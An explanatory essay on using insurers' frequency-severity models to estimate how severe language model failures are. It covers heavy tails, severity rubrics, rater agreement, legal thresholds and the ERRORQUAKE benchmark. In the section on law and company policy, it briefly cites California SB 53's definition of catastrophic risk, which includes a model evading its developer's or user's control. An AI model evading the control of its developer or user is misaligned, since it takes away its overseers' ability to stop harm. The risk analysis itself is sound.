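# Modeling how severe language model failures are, separately from how often they occur

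## Frequency, severity and total loss

Insurers use frequency-severity modeling to estimate how much they will pay out over a year. They estimate how many losses will occur and, separately, how large a single loss tends to be, then combine the two estimates into a probability distribution for the total. Car, home and health insurers use this method, and so do banks when they set aside capital against fraud, lawsuits and computer failures. Insurers and researchers have recently proposed applying it to large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and to AI agents, language models that carry out tasks by operating other software.

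Developers often report a model's reliability as an error rate, the share of test questions it gets wrong. This rate doesn't measure how harmful the errors are. Wang points out in *ERRORQUAKE* (2026) that a wrong publication date and an invented court ruling each count as one error, though their consequences may differ by orders of magnitude. Actuaries model the number of losses separately from their size, and extreme value theory, a branch of statistics, extends their methods to losses larger than any on record. It is an open question whether these methods can estimate severe harm from a language model's outputs, and the answer depends on the methods' assumptions.

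A failure is a model output or action that is wrong or harmful by a stated criterion. Frequency is the number of failures per query or per period of use. Severity is how much harm a single failure does. Exposure is the amount of use, and multiplying frequency by exposure gives the number of failures. At one failure per thousand queries, a model fails ten times in ten thousand queries and a million times in a billion.

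Actuaries customarily assume that frequency grows in proportion to exposure and that severity, the cost per claim, does not depend on exposure, as Frees explains in *Frequency and Severity Models*. Choosing the unit of exposure takes judgment. Car insurers have long used the car-year. Miles driven would track the risk better, but an insurer can hardly know the mileage when it issues the policy, and the driver can misreport it. For AI agents, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, consider a customer's revenue or headcount too crude and prefer to count requests to the model, or tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes.

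### The compound loss model

The total loss in a period is a sum with a random number of terms:

S = X₁ + X₂ + … + X_N

Here N is the number of failures in the period and each X is the loss from one failure. If N is zero, so is S. The standard version also assumes that every X comes from the same distribution and that the X's are independent of one another and of N. *GEMACT* (Pittarello, Luini and Marchione, 2023) states these assumptions formally.

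The mean follows in two steps. If exactly n failures occur, the expected total is n times the average cost, E[X]. Averaging over the possible values of n gives

E[S] = E[N] × E[X]

The variance, which measures how far totals stray from their mean, has two sources. Costs vary from failure to failure, and the number of failures varies from period to period:

Var(S) = E[N] × Var(X) + Var(N) × E[X]²

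N needs a distribution as well. The usual starting point is the Poisson distribution, which describes the count of events that occur independently at a constant rate. It suits a model that answers a great many queries and has the same small chance of failing on each. If failures come in clusters, the count varies more than a Poisson count does, and actuaries may turn to the negative binomial distribution, whose variance exceeds its mean. For a Poisson count with mean λ the variance is also λ, and the formula shrinks to

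Var(S) = λ × E[X²]

Because the variance depends on squared losses, a loss a hundred times larger than another adds ten thousand times as much to it. A few large losses can therefore account for nearly all of the variance, even when they contribute modestly to the mean. The full distribution of S rarely has a simple formula, so actuaries often simulate it. They draw a count, draw that many losses, add them up, and repeat this many thousands of times.

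Multiplying the mean count by the mean severity is safe only if count and severity are unrelated. Ramsahai (2020), in *Connecting actuarial judgment to probabilistic learning techniques with graph theory*, gives the example of professional liability insurance, where claims may be larger in the professions that produce more of them. Something similar could easily happen with a chatbot. Suppose that in half of all weeks it has 100 failures costing $10 each, and in the other half a wave of medical questions brings 300 failures costing $50 each. The mean count is 200 and the mean of the weekly severities is $30. Multiplying them gives $6,000 a week, but the true mean is $8,000. The remedy Ramsahai describes is to find the factor behind both count and severity (here the share of medical questions) and include it in both models.

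### Why actuaries fit the two parts separately

Actuaries mostly prefer to model frequency and severity separately rather than fit one distribution to an insurer's yearly totals, partly because the two have different causes. In Frees's example, drivers in a crowded city have many cheap accidents, while drivers on empty rural roads have fewer but worse ones. A single model of total cost would blur these two effects of traffic density. Peters, Shevchenko and colleagues (2011) make a similar case for banks in *Analytic Loss Distributional Approach Models for Operational Risk*. A growing bank suffers more losses, inflation makes each loss larger, and changing the minimum size at which the bank records a loss changes the count but not the underlying risk. Tightening the criterion for a language model "failure" also changes the count without changing the underlying risk.

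Another reason to model frequency and severity separately is that the amount an insurer pays can depend on how a total loss is divided into claims. With a deductible of $100 per claim, the insurer pays nothing for two losses of $100 but $100 for one loss of $200. Insurers also tend to keep policyholder and claims data in separate files, and only the claims file has the details of each amount.

The split between data sources is even sharper for AI agents. Trout and colleagues propose basing insurance prices on the product of severity, probability and usage. Their probability estimate draws on performance evaluations, which test a system under the conditions its owner expects. Their severity estimate draws on the cost of past incidents and on red teaming, in which testers try to make the system fail as badly as they can. They write that red teaming bounds the upper end of the severity distribution,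 but this is too strong, because the worst failure a red team produces is only a lower bound on the worst possible failure. An upper bound would require some reason to think that nothing worse is possible.

Frequency and severity can also move in opposite directions, and Trout and colleagues think this may be happening. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, Trout's employer, compiled an index of AI incidents that grew by about 100% a year from 2023 to 2025, while its index of usage grew by about 350% a year. Incidents per unit of use therefore fell by roughly 80% over the period. But the largest losses seem to have grown. In 2022, Air Canada's chatbot invented a refund policy, whereas according to a 2025 lawsuit, false statements in Google's AI search cost a Minnesota solar company contracts worth tens of millions of dollars.

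The authors consider the incident data too noisy, and the period it covers too short, to support strong conclusions. The evidence on severity is even weaker because it consists of a handful of cases. It also confounds severity with frequency, because when the number of incidents doubles every year, the largest one on record will tend to grow even if the severity distribution stays the same.

### Two models with the same average

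Two hypothetical models, A and B, each fail 1,000 times on average in a million queries, and the number of failures follows a Poisson distribution. The average cost per failure is $100 for both models. Every model A failure costs $100, while 99.9% of model B's failures cost $10 and 0.1% cost $90,010.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Expected total per million queries | $100,000 | $100,000 |
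| Standard deviation of the total | about $3,200 | about $90,000 |
| Total that covers 99% of periods | about $107,000 | about $370,000 |
| 99% quantile of a single failure | $100 | $10 |
| Tail mass above $1,000 | 0 | 0.1% |
| TVaR, worst 1% of failures | $100 | $9,010 |

The standard deviations come from the Poisson formula. For A, E[X²] is 10,000, and multiplying by 1,000 and taking the square root gives about 3,200. For B, the rare failures contribute 0.001 × 90,010², or about 8.1 million, to E[X²], and the other 99.9% of failures add just under 100. The same steps then give a standard deviation of about 90,000.

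B averages one large loss per million queries. The chance of none in a period of a million queries is e⁻¹, about 37%, and B's total for such a period is around $10,000, a tenth of A's. An evaluator who priced every failure in that period correctly would still conclude that B was ten times cheaper to run. In another 26% of periods, B has two or more large losses and costs $190,000 or more. An evaluator needs about three million queries for a 95% chance of seeing even one large loss, and one is too few to estimate how often they occur.

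The lower rows of the table describe the severity of single failures with three standard measures of the tail, the region of large and rare losses. A quantile, called value-at-risk in finance, is the smallest amount that a loss stays at or below with a given probability. B looks safer when the models are compared by their 99% quantiles. Its quantile is still $10 at the 99.9% level but $90,010 at the 99.95% level. *Loss Data Analytics* (2018), an open textbook by a group of actuaries, lists two weaknesses of the measure: it is sensitive to the chosen level, and it does not reflect anything beyond that level.

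Tail mass is the probability that severity exceeds a given threshold. It shows how often B has large failures, but the 0.1% in the table would be the same whether each of those failures cost $2,000 or $2 billion.

Tail value-at-risk (TVaR), also called conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), is the average severity in the worst x% of cases. In the worst 1% of B's failures, one in ten costs $90,010 and the rest cost $10, so TVaR is $9,010. Averaging the quantiles across the worst 1% gives this figure, and the method also works for continuous distributions. A common shortcut is to average all losses above the 99% quantile. It gives the same answer in the continuous case, but here it would give $90,010 because every $10 failure sits exactly at the quantile and is excluded.

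### Heavy tails and the Pareto distribution

Model B's losses can be large, but they stop at $90,010, so its tail is not heavy. A heavy tail has no upper limit and thins out so slowly that some of the averages in the formulas above may not exist. *Loss Data Analytics* defines it through moments, the averages of X, X², X³ and so on. The tail is light if all of them are finite and heavy if they become infinite from some power onward. Definitions differ slightly in borderline cases such as the lognormal distribution, which has finite moments of every order but which many academic actuaries count as heavy-tailed by another test.

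The standard heavy-tailed model is the Pareto distribution. In the form that the textbook uses, the probability of a loss larger than x is

P(X > x) = (θ / (θ + x))^α

where θ sets the scale and α, the Pareto exponent, sets how fast large losses become rare. Far out in the tail, doubling the size of the loss divides its probability by 2^α. A smaller α therefore means a heavier tail. (Extreme value theory works with the reciprocal, 1/α, as its measure of tail shape.) The mean is finite only if α is above 1, and the variance only if α is above 2.

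A loss distribution can have infinite moments even though every actual loss is finite. In practice, this means that averages computed from past data don't settle as more losses are recorded. When α is between 1 and 2, the variance of total loss is infinite, and the standard deviation computed from past data keeps jumping as new record losses arrive. When α is at or below 1, the average loss also keeps jumping, and no finite premium can equal the expected loss.

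Two Pareto distributions with the same mean can give very different probabilities of an extreme loss, depending on α. If both have a mean of $100, but one has α = 3 and the other α = 1.5, their 99% quantiles are about $730 and $1,030. Estimates from a few hundred failures would be too rough to tell those apart. Yet a loss above $90,000 occurs in about one failure in 92 million with α = 3 and one in 76,000 with α = 1.5, which is about 1,200 times as often.

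Banks already face this problem with operational losses. Most are small and routine, but Peters and colleagues cite the loss that ruined Barings Bank in 1995 and the more recent €4.9 billion loss at Société Générale. They use severity models whose mean and variance can be infinite. Pooling many policies normally makes an insurer's total loss more predictable, but this fails when the tail of the severity distribution is heavy enough, because one loss can exceed all the premiums in the pool.

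Actuaries therefore tend to model large losses separately. The Society of Actuaries' *Modeling Extreme Events* explains that extreme claims usually follow a different pattern from ordinary ones, so a curve fitted to all claims mostly reflects the small ones. The modeler sets a threshold and fits only the claims above it. Raising the threshold keeps ordinary claims from distorting the fit but leaves fewer data points.

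### Five premises for language models

An insurer fits these models to claims, which are amounts of money actually paid. A researcher who studies a language model usually has test outputs and a severity score for each failure. The score is a number that a human rater, a classifier or another model assigns to represent the harm. The researcher can use those scores to estimate the probability of severe harm in real use only if five things are true.

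1. **Severity can be scored on a scale whose distances mean something.** The compound model adds losses together. Dollars add up, but if a failure with score 4 is not in some real sense twice as bad as one with score 2, the sum of the scores means little. Wang scores errors from 0 to 4 and states openly the assumption that such scoring can be reliable. Wang also concedes that a scale with a fixed top cannot establish a heavy tail in the strict sense.

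2. **The tail is regular enough to fit from available data.** The larger failures in the sample must follow a pattern that continues beyond the sample. Model B breaks this premise. However many of its $10 failures an analyst collects, they hold no hint of a $90,010 one.

3. **The sample contains every kind of failure that deployment will.** A fitted tail extends kinds of failure that testers have already seen. It cannot supply a kind that never came up. Trout and colleagues report that the length of task an agent can complete alone doubles about every four months, and that new uses and vulnerabilities appear at a similar pace, so a test set can fall behind quickly.

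4. **Dependence between failures can be modeled.** Independence itself is too much to ask. When many companies build on the same underlying model and it breaks, *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) observes, their insurers all face claims at once, and there is little history from which to estimate how often that happens. The premise is weaker: the dependence must have some form that an analyst can estimate or at least bound.

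5. **Scored severity tracks recorded loss.** A recorded loss is harm that occurred and that someone measured, for example in money or injuries. Scores could easily diverge from it. A rater may give an invented court ruling the top score although any lawyer would catch it, and a low score to a misplaced decimal point in a drug dose. Checking is difficult because public incident databases, according to Trout and colleagues, rarely if ever include exact dollar costs. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) prices the tasks of AI agents as failure probability times mean severity, but it draws the failure probabilities from an assumed distribution, so its pricing errors measure distance from simulated losses and not from claims.

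Estimating the dollar loss in a deployment's worst year requires all five. Comparing the severity of two models' failures on a shared test requires only a meaningful scale and, to extrapolate beyond the observed failures, a regular tail.

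## Scoring how bad a failure is

Suppose a chatbot tells a patient to take ten times the correct dose of a drug. One rater might score the text, by how wrong it is or how easily a reader would notice the mistake. Another might score the potential harm, which is what would probably happen if the patient followed the advice. The recorded loss could differ from both, because a pharmacist might catch the error before it does any harm, or nobody might catch it and the patient could die. The severity scales researchers use for language models measure the text or the potential harm.

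Scores also differ in what arithmetic they support. An ordinal scale gives only an order, so a 4 is worse than a 3 but the size of the gap is undefined. On an interval scale, such as degrees Celsius, the step from 2 to 3 is the same size as the step from 3 to 4. On a ratio scale, such as dollars or deaths, zero also means none, so 4 is twice as much as 2. The compound loss model adds losses together, so it needs a ratio scale.

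Averaging ordinal scores can put two models in the wrong order. If every failure of one model scores 3 on a scale from 1 to 5, and another model's failures score 1 half the time and 4 the other half, the averages are 3 and 2.5, so the first model looks worse. But an ordinal scale would be just as valid with the labels 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000. With those labels, the same failures average 100 and about 500, so the second model looks worse.

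### Clinical advice and vulnerable users

The World Health Organization sorts harm to patients into five classes: none, mild, moderate, severe and death. Mild harm means symptoms with minimal or short-term loss of function that need minimal intervention at most. Moderate harm requires more intervention, such as an additional procedure, or it lengthens a hospital stay or causes long-term damage. Severe harm requires life-saving or other major treatment and involves a shortened life or major permanent damage. Harm is classed as death if the incident, on the balance of probabilities, caused a death or brought it forward in the short term.

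Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) used these classes to rate advice in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*. They took 61 published hospital cases and wrote 259 bad next steps that an inexperienced clinician might suggest. They then presented these steps to language models as a clinician's own reasoning and counted how often the models repeated them. Experienced clinicians rated the harm each step could do.

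The order of the WHO classes is hard to dispute, but the distances between them are undefined. "Moderate" ranges from an extra procedure to a permanent loss of function. The definitions also describe incidents that have already happened, so a clinician rating a suggestion has to imagine its consequences. The researchers wrote the list of bad steps themselves, so the number in each class doesn't measure how common such advice is in practice.

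Potential harm also depends on who receives the advice. Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025), in *Safe for Whom?*, collected answers to health and finance questions from GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. A model judge (a language model prompted to grade other models' outputs) rated each answer from 1 (highly dangerous) to 7 (exceptionally safe), once with no information about the user and once with a profile of a particular person. Health care and finance professionals wrote the profiles to represent low, medium and high vulnerability, considering factors such as debt, isolation and chronic illness.

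For highly vulnerable users, the scores for identical answers fell from about 5 ("safe") to about 3 ("somewhat unsafe") when the rating considered who the user was. Scores for health advice to users of medium vulnerability fell by about one point, and advice to the least vulnerable scored as well as before or better. In a second experiment, the researchers added up to five facts about the user to the question so the model could adapt its answer. This raised the scores for highly vulnerable users from 3 to almost 4, still about a point below the rating that ignored who they were.

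The judge was never checked against human experts, and Kempermann and colleagues warn that the size of the drop depends on the judge, its instructions and the scale. However, all three models showed a drop in both domains. If the drop is real, a severity distribution describes a model together with its users, so an insurer covering a debt-advice charity can't use the distribution measured for a bank's wealth-management chatbot.

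Another drawback of this scale for frequency-severity modeling is that the judge based its score on the likelihood of harm, the severity of harm and the adequacy of any safeguards in the answer. A low score could therefore mean a likely minor harm or an unlikely severe one, which actuaries try to distinguish.

*MHSafeEval* (Lee, Achananuparp and colleagues, 2026) scores simulated counseling conversations for severity from 1 to 5, also with a model judge, and counts any score of 2 or higher as a clinically significant failure. It converts the score into a "vulnerability" between 0 and 1 with the formula (5 − severity) / 4, so lower values are worse. Each point of severity changes the result by 0.25, so going from 4 to 5 counts as much as going from 1 to 2.

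### Errors in translation and transcription

Researchers who study text errors have gone further by assigning a severity to each mistake. Optical character recognition (OCR) software turns an image of text into characters. Its standard measure, the character error rate (CER), is the number of character edits needed to correct the output, divided by the length of the correct text. *Equal CER, Unequal Damage* (Nguyen and Zang, 2026) replaces the count of edits with a sum of severities. A reader can easily correct *strategicallv*, but changing the agency name AGFD to ACFD gives the agency a different name with no obvious sign of an error. The same substitution can also differ in severity from one line to another. In one line, a reader can recover a changed Vietnamese letter from the rest of the sentence, while in another the same change alters the name of a story's heroine.

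Nguyen and Zang's model judge grades each edit from 0, for a cosmetic change, to 4, for an error that reads perfectly but is false. Severity is the average level, weighted by the probabilities the judge gives to the five levels, divided by 4. They state that this treats the steps as equally spaced. A judge that splits its probability evenly between 0 and 4 produces 0.5, the same as a judge that is certain of level 2, though these are very different findings for someone assessing the risk of rare disasters. The rubric measures content, by how far an error escapes notice and repair, so a wrong name in a fairy tale and a wrong dose on a prescription can both reach the top level.

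They tested the severities against the judgments of human readers of English, Vietnamese and Chinese. When they sorted errors by severity, the top tenth of the list contained 81 to 92% of the damage in the readers' own top tenth, compared with 29 to 55% when they sorted by the ordinary error rate. Across whole transcriptions, the summed severities had rank correlations with readers' ratings of 0.89, 0.87 and 0.76 in the three languages. A plain error count that ignores case, spacing and punctuation reached 0.93, 0.90 and 0.76. Adding up the severities therefore measured total damage no better than counting errors, which is a concern for a method that relies on sums.

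Translation researchers commonly use MQM, in which annotators mark each error and label its type and severity. Popov, Bokhyan and colleagues (2026) use a finer, five-level scale in *Beyond Prompts*. To convert their ratings to MQM, they drop level 1 as negligible, call levels 2 and 3 "minor", and call levels 4 and 5 "major". The conversion erases the difference between major and critical errors, which is the distinction that matters most for modeling the most severe failures.

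### Do raters agree?

Raw agreement between two raters can mislead, because raters who mostly use the same label will often agree by luck. The usual correction is Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

In the clinical study, two clinicians independently rated 114 of the bad next steps and chose the same WHO class for 78.1% of them. Kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, was 0.716. This implies that the clinicians would have agreed on about 23% of the steps by chance.

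Lopez and colleagues also report a kappa of 0.881 with quadratic weights, which treat a disagreement by two classes as four times as serious as a disagreement by one. The higher figure means that most disagreements were between neighboring classes. It is good evidence that clinicians can rank potential harms by severity, but it gives no evidence of how far apart the classes are, because the weights assume equal steps. Where the two clinicians disagreed, the researchers kept the more severe label. This cautious rule pushes the labels of steps with two ratings upward compared with those of the 145 steps that one clinician rated alone.

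The evidence for the mental health scale is weaker. Two experts judged 100 conversations as harmful or not harmful, and Lee and colleagues checked how often those judgments matched a score of at least 2 from the model judge. Agreement ranged from 78 to 87%, but kappa was only 0.33 to 0.39. One expert judged nearly all the conversations harmful, so chance alone would have produced about 80% agreement with that expert. More importantly for the tail, the experts did not rate how harmful each conversation was, so the test supports the distinction between scores of 1 and 2 but does not check the one between 4 and 5.

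Popov and colleagues did examine the upper levels. Three professional linguists independently marked errors in each of 600 English–Russian translations, and the researchers compared one expert's markings with those of the other two. The expert found 65.3% of the errors that a colleague had rated major. The figure fell to 54.0% when the researchers counted only errors that the expert also placed at level 3 or above. So when experts found a colleague's major error, they rated it level 2 or below about one time in six. The drop was similar for models, from 74.7% to 61.3% for GPT-5.4 and from 72.2% to 56.8% for Claude Opus 4.6.

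The researchers conclude that both experts and models underrate major errors, but some of the gap may be ordinary disagreement. When two raters each make random mistakes, the errors that one rates highest will tend to get lower ratings from the other, even if neither is lenient. The totals suggest that this is part of the explanation. The expert under test marked 1.01 major errors per translation, against 1.13 and 1.11 for the two colleagues, a much smaller shortfall than one in six. GPT-5.4 marked 1.55, more than any of the experts, yet still gave low ratings to many errors that the experts considered major.

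| Rater of the same 600 translations | Errors at level 2 or above, per translation | Major (level 4 or 5) | Critical (level 5) | Share that are major |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human expert | 5.28 | 1.01 | 0.28 | 19% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5.09 | 0.77 | 0.34 | 15% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.39 | 1.09 | 0.24 | 25% |
| GPT-5.4 | 5.57 | 1.55 | 0.49 | 28% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 11.96 | 6.12 | 1.59 | 51% |

The last column shows the tail mass above "major", which ranges from 15 to 51% depending on the judge. Most analysts would reject DeepSeek-V3.2 as an outlier, since few of the errors it labeled major matched the experts'. But even between Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, both strong judges on this task, the tail mass differs by a factor of nearly two.

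When minor failures far outnumber major ones, random rating mistakes make the tail look too thick. If 1,000 failures are minor and 50 are major, and raters misplace a tenth of each group, they will report 145 major failures, 100 of which are actually minor. Systematic underrating has the opposite effect, and an analyst who doesn't know which effect is larger can't tell whether the scored tail is too thick or too thin.

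### From score to loss

Even perfect agreement on scores would leave the size of the losses open. Let M be the severity score, treated for the moment as having no upper limit, and suppose that failures become rarer by a constant factor with each point:

P(M ≥ m) = 10^(−bm)

The b-value, b, is the slope of this decline on a logarithmic plot. With b = 1, one failure in ten scores at least 1, and one in a hundred scores at least 2. Now suppose that each point also multiplies the loss by a constant factor:

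L = 10^(cM)

Here the unit of L is the loss at score 0. A loss of at least l requires a score of at least log₁₀(l) / c, and substituting this into the first formula gives

P(L ≥ l) = 10^(−b × log₁₀(l) / c) = l^(−b/c)

This is a Pareto tail with exponent α = b/c. The scores determine b. They contain no information about c, which is a fact about the world outside the rubric. With b = 1, three values of c give these results:

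| c | Each point multiplies the loss by | Pareto exponent α | Mean loss | Chance of a loss at least 1,000 times that at score 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | about 3.2 | 2 | 2 times the loss at score 0 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1 | 10 | 1 | infinite | 1 in 1,000 |
| 2 | 100 | 0.5 | infinite | about 1 in 32 |

The same scores can thus give a finite or an infinite mean loss, depending on whether c is smaller than b. Each additional point makes failures 10^b times rarer and multiplies the loss from each by 10^c. When c is smaller than b, higher scores contribute less and less to the mean, so it is finite. When the two are equal, every point adds the same amount, and when c is larger, each point adds more than the one before, so the mean is infinite in both cases. Even in the mildest of the three cases, where α is exactly 2, the variance is infinite.

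Spacing the scores equally is also an assumption about the tail. If the loss is proportional to the score, L = kM, then P(L ≥ l) = 10^(−bl/k), which is a light, exponential tail. The linear conversions used for OCR errors and counseling conversations would therefore rule out a heavy tail before anyone looked at the losses. That is harmless when the aim is to find bad errors or bad conversations, but an insurer who used the same conversion would be assuming a light tail without checking it against the data.

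Actual rubrics have a top score, which keeps the mean loss finite but distorts any tail fitted to the scores. The mean still depends heavily on c. With whole-number scores from 0 to 4 and the same tenfold decline in frequency per point, the mean loss is about 1.3 times the loss at score 0 if c is 0.5, 4.6 times if c is 1, and 11,000 times if c is 2. When c is 2, the one failure in 10,000 that gets the top score accounts for about 91% of the mean.

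Disagreement between judges adds to the problem, because even a small disagreement can move the estimated exponent α across 1, the boundary between an infinite and a finite mean. The counts of major and critical translation errors give a crude b-value for the step from level 4 to level 5, which is 0.36 with Claude Opus 4.6 as the judge and 0.66 with Gemini 3.1 Pro. If c were 0.5, α would be about 0.7 (an infinite mean) with Claude and 1.3 (a finite mean) with Gemini. Two points on a capped scale can't establish a tail, so these estimates shouldn't be used for pricing.

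Wang's *ERRORQUAKE* takes its name from an analogy with earthquake magnitude, which avoids part of this difficulty because seismologists defined it as the logarithm of a physical quantity. One more unit means about ten times the ground motion on a seismograph and about 32 times the energy, so c is roughly 1.5 for energy. Earthquakes also become about ten times rarer with each unit, which makes b about 1 and α about two-thirds. The mean energy would be infinite if this pattern continued at every magnitude, but the finite size of faults limits how large an earthquake can be. A rubric for language model failures isn't based on a physical measurement. The step from "mild" to "moderate" might multiply the loss by 3 and the step from "severe" to "death" by 100, in which case no single c exists and the losses needn't follow a Pareto distribution. Even for earthquakes, magnitude doesn't determine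 the damage, since a large earthquake under a desert may do less damage than a moderate one under a city.

An analyst could estimate c by matching scored failures at several levels of the scale with the losses that followed. The analyst could instead define the levels by loss: under $100, from $100 to $1,000, from $1,000 to $10,000, and so on. This would make c equal to 1 by construction. But raters would then have to guess dollar amounts, and their guesses would be hardest to check at the top levels, where few losses have occurred.

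### Thresholds in law and company policy

Legislators and AI companies have defined some severity levels in lives and dollars. California enacted SB 53, a law on the most advanced AI models, in September 2025. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss (*California SB 53*, 2025, in the AGORA database of AI laws and policies).

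The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does one of several listed things. It could give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or evade the control of its developer or user. It could also act without meaningful human oversight to carry out a cyberattack or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. Harm from information publicly available elsewhere in a similar form doesn't count.

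OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's policy for dangerous capabilities, sets a much higher threshold. It reserves the term "severe harm" for cases in which thousands of people die or are gravely injured, or economic damage reaches hundreds of billions of dollars. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) described this policy as still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. It also published a companion document on legal compliance, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, whose definition of systemic risk includes foreseeable and material risks of severe harm.

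Deaths and dollars are ratio scales, so these thresholds avoid the trouble with rubrics, but they are still policy choices. An earlier version of the California bill required more than 100 deaths or serious injuries, according to a California Assembly analysis. Combining deaths and dollars into one scale would also require an exchange rate, which neither document gives. Treating the two halves of California's threshold as equal would value one casualty at $20 million, and doing the same with OpenAI's would give roughly $100 million.

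In the compound loss model, California's threshold applies to X, the loss from one failure, not to S, the total loss. A language model that caused a million separate losses of $2,000 would do $2 billion in damage without meeting the definition. The law also does not quantify "foreseeable and material", so it specifies how severe a catastrophe must be but not how probable it must be to count as a risk.

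OpenAI's dollar threshold is at least 200 times California's. How much rarer losses are above the higher threshold than above the lower one depends heavily on the tail. If the ratio is 200 and losses follow a Pareto tail, they are 40,000 times rarer with α = 2 but only 14 times rarer with α = 0.5. The rubrics described earlier can't help choose between these values of α, because they all reach their top score far below either threshold. The top WHO class, for example, begins with a single death.

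### Comparisons that need only the order

A developer comparing how badly two models fail may not need to convert severity to dollars. Tail mass above a fixed level, such as the share of failures rated "severe" or worse, stays the same however the levels are numbered, and so does the level at a given quantile. The mean, variance and TVaR change with the numbering because they average the scores.

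The order of the severity levels is sometimes enough to show which model has the higher expected loss. Suppose model A produces no more failures than model B at or above each level, and fewer at or above at least one level. Then A has the lower expected loss under any conversion that assigns larger losses to higher levels. This assumes that failures at a given level cause the same average loss for both models, and that the same raters scored both.

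Lopez and colleagues provide an example. They ran each case 20 times and kept only the recommendations that a model repeated in more than half of the runs. Averaged over 21 model configurations, the share of harmful suggestions that got through fell from 58.4 to 21.8% for mild harm, from 54.6 to 23.0% for moderate, from 41.0 to 9.7% for severe, and from 32.1 to 5.3% for potentially fatal ones. Because every class improved, nobody has to decide how many mild harms equal a death in order to see that the filter reduced harm from repeated suggestions. (It also removed about a fifth of the helpful suggestions, and the harm classes don't capture what that might cost a patient.)

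They tested GPT-5 with three prompts warning it that the clinician was inexperienced or unsure. All three sharply reduced how often it repeated mildly and moderately harmful suggestions. The share of mild ones that it repeated in most runs fell from 35.6% to 6.8% or less. But under one of the prompts, the share of potentially fatal suggestions that it repeated at least once rose from 40.7% to 51.9%. That is a rise from 11 to 14 suggestions out of 27, so it could be chance. If the increase is real, whether that prompt made GPT-5 safer depends on how many mild harms count as much as one death, which the WHO classes don't define.

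## What error rates and average scores hide

Wang built the *ERRORQUAKE* benchmark to test whether real models with similar error rates differ in the severity of their errors. It contains 10,000 factual questions, written by a language model, in eight fields, including law, history and finance, and at five levels of difficulty. Wang tested 21 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, on these questions and found errors in half to two-thirds of each model's answers.

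### How ERRORQUAKE measures severity

The scale runs from 0, for a correct answer, to 4 in steps of 0.5. A wrong middle name scores 1, a wrong year for a major event scores 2, and the wrong law in answer to a legal question scores 3. An answer scores 3.5 if invented information affects only part of it, and 4 if invented information, such as a court case that never happened, makes up a substantial portion. Like the scale for OCR errors, this one measures the text and not the potential harm.

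Two model judges graded most answers. Wang drew them in rotation from a pool of 22 models and never let a model grade itself. If the two scores were within a point of each other, Wang averaged them. Otherwise a third judge graded the answer and Wang took the median.

Three people also rated a sample of 519 answers. Their averaged ratings were fairly reliable (an intraclass correlation of 0.85, where 1 means no disagreement), and the judges' ranking correlated with theirs at 0.89. Individual judges agreed with each other much less. Their weighted kappa was 0.37, while the two clinicians who rated bad medical advice had a kappa of 0.88 with the same kind of weights.

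The raters sorted the same 519 errors by cause. Of the mildest errors, 71% were failures to retrieve a fact and none were fabrications. Of the errors scored 2 or higher, 39% were fabrications. Wang concludes that severe errors differ from mild ones in kind, not just in degree. But only fabrications can receive the scale's top two scores, so the scoring rules partly account for this result.

To summarize how quickly errors thin out toward the top of the scale, Wang estimates a b-value for each model with a formula from seismology:

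b = 0.434 / (average score − cutoff + 0.25)

The cutoff is the score at which the tail is assumed to start, and the average covers only errors at or above it. The 0.434 is log₁₀(e), and the 0.25 is half a step on the scale, which corrects for rounding. For example, in an initial run of about 4,000 questions, Ministral-14B made 73 errors that scored 2.5 or higher. Their average score was 2.637, which is 0.387 above the rounding-corrected cutoff of 2.25, so b is 0.434 / 0.387, or 1.12. A smaller b means severe errors are more common relative to milder ones above the cutoff.

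Wang treats two models as matched if their error rates differ by less than five percentage points. By the judges' scores, about 120 of the 210 possible pairs are matched, and in 31 of them the 95% confidence intervals for b don't overlap. On what the paper calls human-consensus scores, the number rises to 85. The paper's main example is DeepSeek-V3.2 and Ministral-14B. Both answered about 59% of questions incorrectly, but their b-values differ by 0.47.

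The paper also proves a "non-reducibility theorem", which states that two models can have almost the same error rate but arbitrarily different b-values. The proof fixes the share of wrong answers and spreads those answers over the severity levels with any chosen slope. The theorem is true almost by definition, because the error rate measures frequency and b describes only severity, and it doesn't show how far apart real models are.

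Wang adds that differences in error rate explain only 36% of the variation in b among the 21 models. The other 64% may include real differences in severity, but it also includes estimation error and the effect of giving each model its own cutoff. Knowing which model produced b gives 1.56 bits of information about it, but this figure doesn't separate real differences from noise either. Each model has exactly one estimated b, so knowing the model would reveal its b even if the estimates were pure noise.

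### Slopes that start in different places

The b-value assumes that errors become rarer at a constant rate as severity rises, but another curve fits the scores better for 17 of the 21 models. A model's b-value can therefore depend on the cutoff, which Wang set separately for each model using a measure of fit. The cutoff was 0.5 for DeepSeek-V3.2, so its b-value covers every error, and 2.5 for Ministral-14B, so its b-value covers only the worst few percent.

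The paper reports how many answers reached each severity level in the initial run, which is enough to recalculate b for both models from the same starting point:

| Cutoff | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Ministral-14B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | **0.66** | 0.53 |
| 1.5 | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| 2.0 | 1.19 | 1.18 |
| 2.5 | 0.93 | **1.12** |

The published gap of 0.47 is the difference between the two figures in bold. Ministral-14B has the smaller b at a common cutoff of 0.5, and the two models have nearly the same b at cutoffs of 1.5 and 2.0. DeepSeek-V3.2 has the smaller b at cutoffs of 2.5 and above, but this comparison is based on 44 errors for one model and 73 for the other, and the gap is only about one standard error. Each model made 17 errors that scored 3 or higher.

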